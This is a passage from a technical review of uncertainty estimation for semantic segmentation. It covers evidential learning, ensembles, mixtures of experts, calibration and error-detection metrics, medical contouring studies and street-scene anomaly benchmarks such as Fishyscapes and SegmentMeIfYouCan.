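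Temperature scaling also applies the same temperature to every pixel of every image. Kirscher and colleagues point out that calibration errors vary within an image, especially near boundaries, and *DA-Cal* (2026) calls one shared temperature unrealistic when new images differ from the old ones. In the lidar tests, temperature scaling reduced the overall calibration error from 4.8 to 3.7 per cent, but the error for the class "person" fell only from 62.9 to 57.5 per cent. People occupy few pixels, so they have little effect on the fitted temperature or the overall error.

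Local temperature scaling uses a small network to predict a separate temperature T for each pixel. The original network reads the raw class scores, so it could assign different temperatures to the score pairs (9, 5) and (−1, −5), although both give the same probabilities. Kirscher and colleagues treat this as a defect and remove it by supplying log probabilities instead. This makes sense for calibration, but the overall level of the scores may be worth keeping for detecting unfamiliar input.

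### Evidential learning

Evidential learning makes that level part of the output. For each of C classes, the network produces a non-negative number e(c), the evidence for that class. These numbers set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is:

α(c) = e(c) + 1, S = Σ α(c), p(c) = α(c)/S, u = C/S

Here p(c) is the expected probability of class c, and u is the uncertainty, often called vacuity. u equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. The following example has three classes: road, pavement and car.

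| Evidence (road, pavement, car) | S | Highest probability | Vacuity u | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 0, 0 | 33 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 15, 15, 0 | 33 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

Vacuity depends only on the total evidence, so it is the same for a clear road pixel and for one with the same total split evenly between road and pavement. Predictive entropy is higher for the second pixel. Vacuity is usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty and predictive entropy as total uncertainty. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, still labels vacuity as epistemic.

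Training requires a different loss. In a common version, each pixel contributes

Σ [ (y(c) − p(c))² + p(c)(1 − p(c))/(S + 1) ] + λ·KL

where y(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The squared term favours correct probabilities, and the fraction shrinks as evidence grows. The KL term pulls evidence for the wrong classes towards zero, with a weight λ that usually increases during training.

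This loss can damage the segmentation. Turacan and colleagues tried it with the SalsaNext network on SemanticKITTI, a dataset of suburban lidar scans. Mean IoU fell from 59.7 to 46.5 per cent, IoU for people from 63.7 to 3.7, and IoU for bicycles from 32.2 to zero. Two other evidential losses also did badly on people and bicycles with SalsaNext, but both improved mean IoU with a different network on the same data. Despite missing almost every person, the squared-error version had the lowest calibration error of all the methods with SalsaNext, at 2.5 per cent.

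Turacan and colleagues attribute such losses to using the same outputs both to choose the class and to set the amount of evidence. Their network has one output for class probabilities π(c) and another for a single strength s, and sets the evidence for each class to e(c) = s·π(c). With three classes and π = 0.90 for the leading class, that class's final probability is 0.48 at s = 1 and 0.85 at s = 30, but the leading class stays the same. Training raises s where the network gives the correct class a high probability and lowers it elsewhere. Mean IoU, averaged over three datasets and two networks, was 53.5 per cent, compared with 53.4 for the plain network.

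The strength output therefore acts more as a learned prediction of correctness than as a measure of missing knowledge. It will be low on a blurred boundary, where the uncertainty is aleatoric, but its training does not cover objects absent from the training data. It also did not solve the problem with rare classes. On a rural dataset, the overall calibration error was 2.8 per cent, the best in that test, but the error for the class of people was still 54.2 per cent.

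### Evidential uncertainty and the amount of training data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data grow, as it did in Kendall and Gal's dropout experiments. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of evidential losses the ideal solution does not behave this way. If η(c) is the true probability of class c for a given input, training drives the parameters towards

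α(c) = 1 + ν·η(c), so that u = C/(C + ν)

The developer chooses ν, which equals 1/λ, and it does not depend on the size of the training set. With three classes and ν = 30, vacuity on familiar input tends to 0.09 whether there are a thousand training images or a million. Raising ν to 300 lowers vacuity to 0.01 without any new data.

The proof assumes that training reaches the ideal solution. The squared-error loss has no such simple formula, but Shen and colleagues argue that it too has a fixed target. In their experiments on small photographs, accuracy rose as the training set grew while the epistemic measure stayed almost constant, which agreed with the theory. The aleatoric measure changed with λ, although it should depend only on the data. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, also concluded that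 the epistemic measures are relative, not absolute.

Defenders of evidential learning have mostly accepted the result but disagreed about what follows from it. An evidential network has one fixed set of weights, so it cannot represent uncertainty about those weights. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that vacuity instead measures "distributional" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the class probabilities given that one network. On increasingly corrupted photographs, vacuity rose together with two other measures of distributional uncertainty, while an ensemble's measure of epistemic uncertainty did not follow the same pattern. This interpretation is coherent, but under it vacuity does not indicate whether more data would help.

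*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) changes the method by multiplying the estimated class probabilities by n·d(x), where n is the number of training examples and d(x) estimates how densely those examples lie around the input x. The evidence then works like a count of similar examples. With three classes and a count of 30, vacuity is 0.09, and with ten times as much data it falls to 0.01. The network still needs only one pass. Estimating d(x) is difficult, however. Shen and colleagues found that evidential methods with density models may perform poorly even in moderately many dimensions, and segmentation networks often describe each pixel with hundreds of numbers.

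Shen and colleagues' own remedy moves the extra computation to training. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. This method was among the best they tested for detecting unfamiliar images and wrong labels.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on search results, defends the values more modestly, as a useful proxy. Shen and colleagues also accept evidential learning as an efficient detector of unfamiliar input. They show that it closely resembles energy-based detection, which uses the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. That sum is about 8,250 for scores of 9 and 5 but 0.37 for scores of −1 and −5, so it separates two pixels with identical softmax probabilities. On this evidence, vacuity can rank pixels within one model, but an operator cannot infer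 from a value of 0.09 how much training data supports the label.

### Several decoders or a small head on a shared backbone

A sub-ensemble consists of several decoders that share one encoder. Training updates the encoder and the decoders, and the uncertainty map shows the entropy or variance of the decoders' averaged predictions. Disagreement between decoders is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but only about the decoder weights.

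The saving depends on how small the decoders are. In Landgraf and colleagues' network, going from one decoder to ten raised the time to process a Cityscapes image from 59 to 315 milliseconds. Each additional decoder added about 28 milliseconds, or about half the time of the complete plain network.

Dijk, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Uncertainty Quantification with Simplex Semantic Segmentation for Terrain Traversability*, added a much smaller head, with 1,285 weights (0.01 per cent of the model), to a network for off-road robots. The method assigns each of six terrain classes a fixed vector, called a prototype, with all prototypes equally far apart. Training moves each pixel's features towards the prototype of its class. At test time, a pixel whose features are far from every prototype gets a high uncertainty, which is intended to reveal input unlike the training data.

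They tested whether pixels from other image collections received higher uncertainty than pixels from the robot's own test set. On images of fog and fire, the uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.881, while softmax confidence had 0.478, slightly worse than chance. On ordinary driving images, the two were almost equal, at 0.859 and 0.853. The absolute values are hard to interpret because the test counted every pixel of the other collections as unfamiliar, including trees and sky that resembled the training images. The uncertainty was also high along the edges of familiar regions, so distance to a prototype does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. They also had not calibrated the uncertainty.

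### Disagreement in a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts combines several networks, the experts, using weights that depend on the image. A small additional network, the gate, computes the weights:

p(c) = Σ w(e)·p(e, c), with the sum running over the experts e

In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, the researchers trained one expert on urban scenes and the other on highway scenes from A2D2, a driving dataset, then froze both and trained the gate on all the images. They computed predictive entropy for total uncertainty, mutual information for epistemic uncertainty, and the variance of the experts around the combined prediction, which mixes the two. They also measured the entropy of the gate's weights, which shows how evenly the gate divides the image between experts.

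The weighting can hide disagreement between experts. Suppose the highway expert gives "road" a probability of 0.95, the urban expert gives it 0.30, and the gate weights them 0.9 and 0.1. The combined probability is 0.885, with an entropy of 0.36, whereas a simple average would give 0.625 and an entropy of 0.66. The lower uncertainty is justified if the highway expert suits the scene, but otherwise the map understates uncertainty that a simple average would have shown. The gate's own entropy is of little use for detecting such cases, because it hardly differed between familiar and unfamiliar images.

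The study compared the mixture with a dropout network run twice per image and with a simple average of the same two experts. On 1,421 road scenes of a type absent from training, the mixture segmented more accurately than both and was better calibrated on every measure except the largest error in any confidence band. The comparison with the average favours the mixture, since averaging gives a highway expert half the weight even on a city street.

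On artificially corrupted images, the ranking of the methods depended on the uncertainty measure. One score is the percentage of image patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. With mutual information, the mixture scored 93.2 per cent, dropout 84.8 and the simple average 78.0. With predictive entropy, the mixture scored 79.0 per cent, dropout 87.6 and the simple average 79.5. The simple average often had the lower calibration error on these images.

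On Cityscapes, where the experts differed only in their starting weights and had no specialities, the advantage disappeared:

| Method on Cityscapes | Mean IoU | Calibration error (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 2 passes | 64.1% | 1.8% |
| Average of 2 experts | 64.0% | 1.7% |
| Mixture of 2 experts | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Average of 10 experts | 63.9% | 1.8% |
| Mixture of 10 experts | 63.5% | 1.9% |

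A gate therefore seems worth adding when the experts have different strengths. It saves no time over an ensemble in this design, because every expert processes every image.

### Uncertainty in segmentation foundation models

In a paper published in August 2026, Landgraf and colleagues compared four uncertainty methods on the foundation model SAM2 (Segment Anything Model 2). Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. The researchers joined SAM2's smallest encoder to a standard decoder, DPT, and trained the result on Cityscapes and on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs with 40 classes. They also tested the Cityscapes models on Cityscapes images with synthetic rain and fog. The table gives mean IoU in per cent and the time per Cityscapes image.

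| Method | Cityscapes | NYUv2 | Rain | Fog | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.6 | 43.6 | 46.7 | 54.0 | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8 | 43.6 | 49.0 | 56.5 | 203 ms |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 76.1 | 38.2 | 49.4 | 54.5 | 656 ms |
| Ten decoders | 74.4 | 39.1 | 45.7 | 51.1 | 315 ms |
| Evidential learning | 70.8 | 37.9 | 40.9 | 51.0 | 73 ms |

Evidential learning and the ten decoders reduced accuracy on all four datasets. Dropout reduced it by 5.5 points on NYUv2 and half a point on Cityscapes, while augmentation barely reduced it on any dataset. The decoders may have reduced accuracy because training updated only one at a time, so each received about a tenth of the updates. The researchers had already given evidential learning separate outputs for segmentation and evidence, after a shared output reduced accuracy drastically.

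They also measured calibration error, the share of low-uncertainty pixels that were labelled correctly, and the share of wrongly labelled pixels that had high uncertainty. "High" meant above the median for that image, so a random map would mark about half the wrong pixels as uncertain. On Cityscapes, the ten decoders marked 91.7 per cent of the wrong pixels, the plain network 76.2 per cent and evidential learning 51.1 per cent. Evidential learning, the fastest alternative to softmax, was thus barely better than chance there, although it reached 75.1 per cent in rain.

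No method was consistently well calibrated. Augmentation cut the calibration error in rain from 5.1 to 0.8 per cent but raised it in fog from 3.1 to 7.5 per cent. Pretraining on a very large image collection does not remove the problem. Smith and Ferrie note that foundation models, including some based on DINOv2, dominated BRAVO, an earlier robustness competition, but their own DINOv2 networks showed no such advantage.

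### Cost, training and known weaknesses

Temperature scaling is the practical option among these methods when a team cannot retrain the network. The times below come from the lidar and SAM2 experiments, so they will differ on other hardware and networks.

| Method | Cost at test time | Training needed | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | None | Often too confident on unfamiliar input |
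| Temperature scaling | Almost none | One number, fitted on held-out labelled images | The same correction for every pixel |
| Evidential learning | About 25% more time | Whole network, with a new loss | Can lose accuracy; vacuity depends on λ |
| Separate strength output | About 9% more time | Network with an added head | Rare classes remain badly calibrated |
| Prototype head | 0.01% more weights | Network with an added head | Uncalibrated; also high at familiar edges |
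| Ten decoders | About 5 times the time | Encoder and ten decoders | Encoder errors reach every decoder |
| Mixture of experts | One pass per expert, plus the gate | Experts, then the gate | The gate can hide disagreement |

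## Checking whether the uncertainty map marks the errors

An uncertainty map can look convincing and still miss the model's errors. To check a map, researchers run the model on images that have a reference segmentation, record which pixels it misclassified, and compare these errors with the uncertainty map. There are several ways to make this comparison, and the same map can score very well on one and badly on another.

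### An example with a million pixels

Suppose a model labels 1,000,000 pixels and gets 3 per cent of them wrong. Its uncertainty map flags the most uncertain 10 per cent of pixels, which include 70 per cent of the errors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 21,000 | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| Correct | 79,000 | 891,000 | 970,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are wrong, here 21 per cent. Recall is the share of wrong pixels that the map flags, here 70 per cent. Flagging pixels at random would give a precision of 3 per cent, so the map's precision is seven times what chance would give. But an operator who checks every flagged pixel still looks at almost four correct pixels for each wrong one, and 9,000 errors stay unmarked. Precision and recall would be the same whether those errors were slivers along the outlines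 of buildings or one block of 90 by 100 pixels containing a whole pedestrian.

Real networks come close to these figures, as Some and Namboodiri found in *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2024). They computed entropy from a single pass of SegFormer, a transformer-based network, on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. Flagging 9.4 per cent of pixels caught 83 per cent of the errors at a precision of 26 per cent. Flagging 4.9 per cent raised precision to 37 per cent but caught only 64 per cent of the errors.

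### Calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts pixels into M bins by stated confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|, with the sum running over the bins m

Here nₘ is the number of pixels in bin m and N is the total.

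Suppose the model in the example gives every flagged pixel a confidence of 79 per cent and every other pixel 99 per cent. Both figures match the observed accuracy exactly, so ECE is zero. Yet 9,000 of the 900,000 unflagged pixels are wrong, and the map cannot show which ones because they all have the same confidence. A model that gave every pixel a confidence of 97 per cent would also have an ECE of zero, and its map would be a single colour.

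The ECE weights each bin by the number of pixels in it, so a large, well-calibrated background can mask poor calibration in a small region. For example, a scan might have 990,000 background voxels, all classified correctly with confidence near 100 per cent, and 10,000 voxels around a tumour, where confidence is 95 per cent but accuracy is only 65 per cent. The 30-point gap around the tumour adds only 0.3 percentage points to the ECE.

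One remedy is to leave out the distant background. In *Calibration and Uncertainty Visualisation in Medical Image Segmentation*, Reitani studied lymph node segmentation on 45 CT scans and measured calibration only in and within 15 mm of the segmented structures. In that region, temperature scaling cut the plain network's ECE from 6.1 to 2.7 per cent without changing which voxels were the most uncertain.

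A network can also be poorly calibrated and still detect its errors well. OneFormer, another network that Some and Namboodiri tested on Cityscapes, was so underconfident that its ECE averaged 84 per cent per image, against 1.6 per cent for SegFormer. Yet an uncertainty score based on the gap between the two highest probabilities separated wrong pixels from correct ones within an image almost equally well for the two networks, with AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.914.

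### AUROC, precision and recall

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pixel is more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one, and it takes every possible threshold into account. It equals the area under the curve of recall against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct pixels that the map flags. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 8.1 per cent. Joining that one point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of 0.81.

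An AUROC of 0.81 looks better than a precision of 21 per cent, and the difference grows as errors become rarer. If only 0.3 per cent of pixels were wrong, with recall and the false-alarm rate unchanged, the AUROC would still be 0.81. But the map would flag about 83,300 pixels, of which only 2,100 would be wrong, a precision of 2.5 per cent. A precision-recall curve shows this drop because it ignores the many correct, unflagged pixels.

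Precision and recall can also mislead unless the reader knows how many pixels were wrong. Some and Namboodiri ran DRN, an older network trained on daytime streets, on night photographs of Zurich, and describe the precision of 69 per cent and recall of 81 per cent as good. But their rule flagged 77 per cent of all pixels, and the three figures together imply that roughly two thirds of pixels were wrong. Flagging the same share at random would have given a precision of about 66 per cent and a recall of 77 per cent. The AUROC of 0.61 is a fairer measure of that map.

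All these scores also average over classes. For SegFormer on Cityscapes, AUROC was 0.97 for sky and 0.95 for cars, but 0.76 for poles and 0.72 for walls. It tended to be highest for large, common classes.

### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows how useful the map is for deciding which predictions to keep. The researcher discards pixels from most to least uncertain and plots the error rate among those that remain (the risk) against the share that remains (the coverage). In the example, risk falls from 3 per cent at full coverage to 1 per cent at 90 per cent coverage. A perfect map would bring it to zero at 97 per cent coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises the result, and lower is better.

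The curve depends on the quality of the segmentation as well as the quality of the map. If a model gets 1 per cent of its pixels wrong and its uncertainty map is pure noise, its curve is flat at 1 per cent error. This model still matches the example model at 90 per cent coverage and beats it at full coverage. Kahl and colleagues, who used the area under the curve (AURC) to rank whole images, therefore added a version that removes the effect of segmentation quality.

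### Why maps light up along every boundary

With two classes, tumour and background, the label changes where the tumour's probability crosses 0.5, which is also where entropy is highest. The uncertainty map will therefore have a bright line along every outline, whether or not the outline is correct, unless the probability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 between neighbouring pixels.

Training encourages the predicted probabilities to change gradually across an edge. A pixel there may contain two materials, and annotators place the line a pixel or two apart on similar images, so intermediate probabilities give the lowest average loss. In the retinal photographs that Maganti studied, the reference labels mark vessel edges to the exact pixel, while the model's probabilities change over two or three pixels. Repeated prediction also produces high uncertainty at edges, because a slight shift of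 the outline between samples changes labels only there.

Many errors lie on edges, so a map that does little more than trace outlines can still get a respectable score. Maganti and Gowda found that AUROC was consistently lower inside the boundary band than over the whole image. They also compared two observers' outlines of the same retinal vessels. The observers disagreed on 5.3 per cent of pixels, and 91.7 per cent of that disagreement lay within two pixels of a boundary. Mutual information found the disputed pixels fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.81, but among those pixels every method was close to chance at telling the model's errors from its correct labels. Leaving out the disputed pixels removed less than half of the drop in AUROC at boundaries, so disagreement between observers explained only part of it.

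*Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a measure of how strongly a map concentrates on the outline:

BUC = μ(in) / (μ(in) + μ(out))

Here μ(in) is the average uncertainty within a chosen distance of the predicted boundary, and μ(out) is the average elsewhere. Averages of 0.30 and 0.02 give a value of 0.94. A high value is not a problem if the errors are on the boundary, but the formula does not use the errors, so it can only supplement the other tests.

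Reitani calls the bright outline "trivial uncertainty", because two experienced doctors may also draw slightly different borders. Thresholded entropy from an ensemble of five networks caught 62 per cent of the wrong voxels in the 15 mm region, at a precision of 35 per cent. Leaving out a 2 mm band around the predicted boundary cut the recall of standard maps by up to 37 per cent, so much of their apparent success had come from that band.

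Reitani's alternative subtracts the entropy that is typical at a voxel's distance from the boundary. If entropy is typically 0.50 at 1 mm and 0.02 at 10 mm, a value of 0.40 at 1 mm becomes −0.10, while 0.30 at 10 mm becomes 0.28 and stands out. Outside the band, this adjusted map flagged about 56 per cent of the errors, more than the standard maps. But it also produced more false alarms over the full region, where the ensemble's precision fell from 35 to 28 per cent.

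The errors an operator most needs help with may be far from any true boundary. Maganti describes bright reflections on the retina that the model labelled as vessels with high confidence. Neither dropout nor augmentation reliably detected these errors, which Maganti considers the most dangerous for clinical use. Because they are rare compared with boundary errors, missing all of them would hardly lower overall recall.

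### Training a model to be uncertain only where it is wrong

Clinicians have to check automatic contours before radiotherapy, and uncertainty inside a correctly outlined organ wastes their time. In *Improving Error Detection in Deep Learning based Radiotherapy Autocontouring using Bayesian Uncertainty*, Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues tried to remove this uncertainty during training. Their network uses FlipOut, which learns an average and a spread for each weight in some layers and draws new weights on every pass. They measure uncertainty as the predictive entropy over the passes.

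At any threshold, each voxel falls into one of the four cells of the table above. The accuracy-versus-uncertainty score (AvU) is the share in the two desirable cells:

AvU = (correct and certain + wrong and uncertain) / all voxels

The training loss adds −ln AvU, averaged over a range of thresholds, to the ordinary segmentation loss. Voxel counts jump when a voxel crosses a threshold, so they provide no useful gradient for training. The method therefore replaces them with sums of smooth terms. In the later version, for instance, a correct and certain voxel contributes p·(1 − tanh u), where p is its highest class probability and u is its entropy.

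AvU is flawed as a test score because a blank map can score well. In the million-pixel example, a blank map would score 0.97, higher than the actual map's 0.912, since nearly all pixels would be correct and certain. Mody (2026) noticed in *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy* that plain networks scored well for this reason, and relied on AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve instead.

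In the first experiments, with 33 training scans, the new loss raised AUROC by 5.6 per cent on one head-and-neck test set and 5.9 per cent on another. Most of the gain came from lower uncertainty in correct regions. But in one salivary gland, every version of the model drew part of the contour wrongly and showed no uncertainty there. Mody and colleagues suggest that the small training set caused this.

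Mody's later study compared 11 models on four test sets. Like the first experiments, it counted only "failures", errors large enough to need correction, as wrong. It treated smaller inaccuracies, about the size of the differences between clinicians' contours, as correct. This is a sensible way to handle the boundary problem, but it means the figures are not comparable with those from studies that count every wrong pixel. Each cell below gives AUROC, then the area under the precision-recall curve.

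| Test set | Plain network | FlipOut | FlipOut with AvU loss | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, same trial as training | 0.730 / 0.210 | 0.741 / 0.221 | 0.761 / 0.251 | 0.786 / 0.257 |
| Head and neck, different population | 0.622 / 0.241 | 0.648 / 0.277 | 0.658 / 0.301 | 0.647 / 0.282 |
| Prostate, same clinic as training | 0.925 / 0.280 | 0.947 / 0.291 | 0.957 / 0.305 | 0.943 / 0.300 |
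| Prostate, different equipment | 0.879 / 0.221 | 0.891 / 0.257 | 0.906 / 0.262 | 0.916 / 0.284 |

The AvU loss gave FlipOut small but statistically significant gains on every test set. It did not help the plain network, perhaps because the loss needs some uncertainty to work with. The ensemble, which has about three times as many parameters, did better on two test sets and worse on the other two. Mody judged from the example images that the ensemble showed more uncertainty in correct regions, which is not visible in the summary figures.

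The table also shows how much the choice of metric matters. With the AvU loss, AUROC was 0.957 on the familiar prostate scans and 0.658 on the unfamiliar head-and-neck scans, but the precision-recall areas were almost identical, at 0.305 and 0.301. The precision-recall area depends on how common failures are, so similar values do not mean that the two maps are equally good. The low value for the prostate scans does mean that a clinician using that map could still check many correct voxels, despite the AUROC of 0.957.

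Mody also tested five training methods designed to improve calibration. One of them, label smoothing, trains the network on slightly softened labels instead of absolute ones. On both head-and-neck test sets, it had the lowest ECE of all 11 models but also the lowest AUROC and precision-recall area, so a developer who chose a model by ECE alone would have picked the worst one for finding errors. Some of the five methods also made the model uncertain along contours that were already accurate.

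None of this shows that clinicians work faster or find more errors with the new maps. Mody proposes studying the corrections clinicians make in response to these maps, and the effect on radiation dose.

### ValUES and the separation of the two kinds

ValUES (Kahl et al., 2024) examined whether measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty capture the kind of uncertainty they are named for. Many papers had assumed that they do. For example, three papers assigned test-time augmentation to one kind or the other without testing the claim.

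The researchers split each method into four parts: the network, the source of the predictions, the uncertainty measure and the reduction to one value per image. For each dataset, they kept the network fixed and varied the other three. The sources of predictions were a plain network, dropout, an ensemble of five, augmentation, and a stochastic segmentation network, which learns to produce several plausible segmentations of one image.

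Besides the artificial shapes and lung scans, the study used street scenes from the video game GTA5 for training and real ones from Cityscapes as unfamiliar input. It made the street scenes ambiguous by randomly switching the labels of five classes, such as road and car, to a duplicate class a third of the time. A good aleatoric measure should produce a map that correlates with the known ambiguity, and a good epistemic measure should separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

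| Question | Expected | Artificial shapes | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do aleatoric measures capture ambiguity? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Do epistemic measures capture ambiguity? | No | No | Often yes | No |
| Do epistemic measures detect unfamiliar images? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do aleatoric measures detect unfamiliar images? | No | Depends on the ambiguity in the data | Partly | Mostly not |

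Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty failed most clearly on the lung scans, where raters disagree mainly about the borders of nodules. It worked better on the street scenes, where the ambiguity covered whole objects. Because success depends on the data, Kahl and colleagues ask anyone who claims a separation to demonstrate it and show that it is useful. They also found that augmentation behaved like dropout and ensembles, so it was better suited to epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the view that it captures aleatoric uncertainty.

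Ensembles were the most reliable choice across the five uses tested, which included calibration and finding badly segmented images. Total uncertainty was consistently the best measure for calibration, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty brought no benefit there.

### A benchmark on satellite images

In *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, Rey, Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took the ValUES result as a reason not to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They asked whether total uncertainty identifies misclassified pixels, whether discarding uncertain pixels improves the segmentation, and whether the map reveals corrupted parts of an image. They used PASTIS, with 2,433 image series of French farmland and 18 crop types, and ForTy, with about 200,000 samples of forest and other land cover from around the world.

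One study compared three network designs on PASTIS, each as a plain network, an ensemble of five and a stochastic segmentation network. The methods had only limited success at finding wrong pixels. Network design mattered far more than the uncertainty method, and the transformer clearly beat the two convolutional networks. ValUES could not have shown this effect of network design because it used one network per dataset.

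Ensembles segmented best, with a mean IoU of 66.2 per cent for the transformer ensemble against 64.8 for the single network, but their uncertainty maps were no better at marking errors. They still scored highest when the researchers discarded uncertain pixels, but that score, like the risk-coverage curve, depends on the quality of the segmentation as well as the uncertainty. In all four of Mody's test sets of scans, the ensemble marked failures better than the plain network, so the satellite result may not hold for other data.

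One minus the highest class probability was better than entropy at finding wrong pixels, but entropy was better at finding pixels to which the researchers had added noise. Variance between the members of an ensemble did poorly at finding wrong pixels. Networks trained on noisy images largely stopped marking noise of the same strength as uncertain. This is reasonable, since they had learned to segment images despite the noise, but their maps would not warn an operator about the kinds of image fault seen in training.

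Average uncertainty over an image correlated with the image's IoU much more closely than uncertainty at individual pixels correlated with errors there. Rey and colleagues recommend setting aside labelled images for testing uncertainty, because the results varied between networks and datasets. They also warn that judging maps by eye can make them seem more reliable than they are.

### Questions to ask of a published map

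- Which pixels count as wrong? Some studies count every mismatch with the reference, and others only those large enough to need correcting.
- What share of all pixels is wrong, and what share does the map flag? Without both, nobody can compare its precision and recall with those of random flags.
- Does the paper report calibration near the objects of interest and for rare classes, or only over the whole image?
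- How many errors does the map catch away from boundaries? A useful comparison is a "map" that simply marks a band along every predicted outline.
- Does it beat one minus the highest probability from the same network?
- Did the researchers choose the threshold on different images from those they report? Some and Namboodiri found that the scale of uncertainty varied so much between images that they had to set a new threshold for each one.
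- Do the results include images from another hospital, city or camera?
- How large are the biggest errors that the map leaves unmarked? A missed pedestrian and a thousand edge pixels may count the same in the total.
- How did the researchers select the example images? A random draw, or a stated rule such as the best, median and worst cases, is more informative than a few striking successes. The colour scale needs checking as well, because stretching it separately for each image puts bright areas on every map, even when the model was confident throughout.

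## Objects and scenes the model was not trained on

A network trained on Cityscapes must assign one of 19 classes to every pixel, even when none of them fits. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene containing a tiger, which the network labels "person" with high confidence. Softmax compares the classes only with one another, so a class whose score is 6 higher than each of the other 18 gets a probability of 0.96, however badly the tiger matches it. Splitting the probability evenly would better reflect the poor match, but ordinary training does not encourage this, because every pixel used in training belongs to one of the 19 classes.

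An unfamiliar object in a familiar street is a different problem from an unfamiliar scene. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between classes missing from the network's list and known classes that look different from the training images. Cargo lost on a motorway belongs to a missing class, whereas a snow-covered road is still road. More labelled images of snowy roads would help the network recognise them, but it could never label a horse correctly if its fixed list had no horse class. Williams and colleagues therefore argue that uncertainty about missing classes is aleatoric, although other researchers use epistemic measures to look for it.

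An operator needs to see a single unfamiliar object marked, but needs a warning about much of the image when the whole scene is unfamiliar. If a method flags anything unfamiliar, the operator can miss a lost crate among false alarms about the road surface.

### Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Fishyscapes uses three datasets to test whether uncertainty picks out unknown objects in street scenes. For Static, Blum and colleagues made 1,000 hidden test images by pasting cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects into Cityscapes scenes. They added artificial fog to some backgrounds so that nobody could find the object by comparing the image with the original. They made Web the same way, using new objects from the internet that they planned to replace every three months. Lost & Found has 275 real test photographs of small objects on roads. The researchers left out scenes where the hazard was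 a child or a bicycle because Cityscapes contains both.

The main score is average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. A random map's average precision equals the share of pixels that are anomalous, which is 0.3 per cent on Lost & Found. A second score, FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels that the map flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones.

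In 2019, softmax entropy had an average precision of 2.9 per cent on Lost & Found and 15.4 per cent on Static. Mutual information from dropout did better, at 9.8 and 48.7 per cent, but the dropout network's mean IoU on Cityscapes was 73.8 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for the plain network. On Lost & Found, detecting 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels meant wrongly flagging 44.8 per cent of the other pixels with entropy and 38.5 per cent with dropout (FPR95).

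Pasted objects can make a method look better than it is. A method that measured how unusual each pixel's features were scored 78.9 per cent on the March 2019 version of Web. By June the researchers had improved the blending by adding motion blur and matching the colours more closely, and the method's score fell to 41.9 per cent, while dropout's hardly changed. The first method had probably been detecting the pasting as well as the objects.

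*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs and keeps its test labels private. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web with 26 types of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the picture. The obstacle track has 327 images of stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps and other things lying on the road. Only the road area is evaluated, and anything on it is an obstacle whether or not its class is known, so there is no need to decide whether a rickshaw, for example, is a kind of car.

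### A missed obstacle 100 metres away

Suppose two identical crates stand on the road, one 10 metres ahead in the next lane and the other 100 metres ahead in the car's own lane. The near crate covers 200 by 150 pixels in the image, and the far one covers 20 by 15. The map marks every pixel of the near crate, misses the far one, and raises no false alarms.

| | Per pixel | Per object |
|---|---|---|
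| Found | 30,000 of 30,300 | 1 of 2 |
| Recall | 99% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.995 | 0.67 |

F1 combines recall and precision as 2TP/(2TP + FN + FP), where TP is the number of hits, FN the number of misses and FP the number of false alarms. Missing the far crate doesn't affect FPR95, because the near crate alone supplies more than 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels. At 100 km/h the car reaches the far crate in 3.6 seconds.

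Chan and colleagues therefore score objects as well as pixels. For each real object k, they take the union K of all predicted regions that touch it, and the set A of pixels that belong to other real objects:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K| / |(k ∪ K) \ A|

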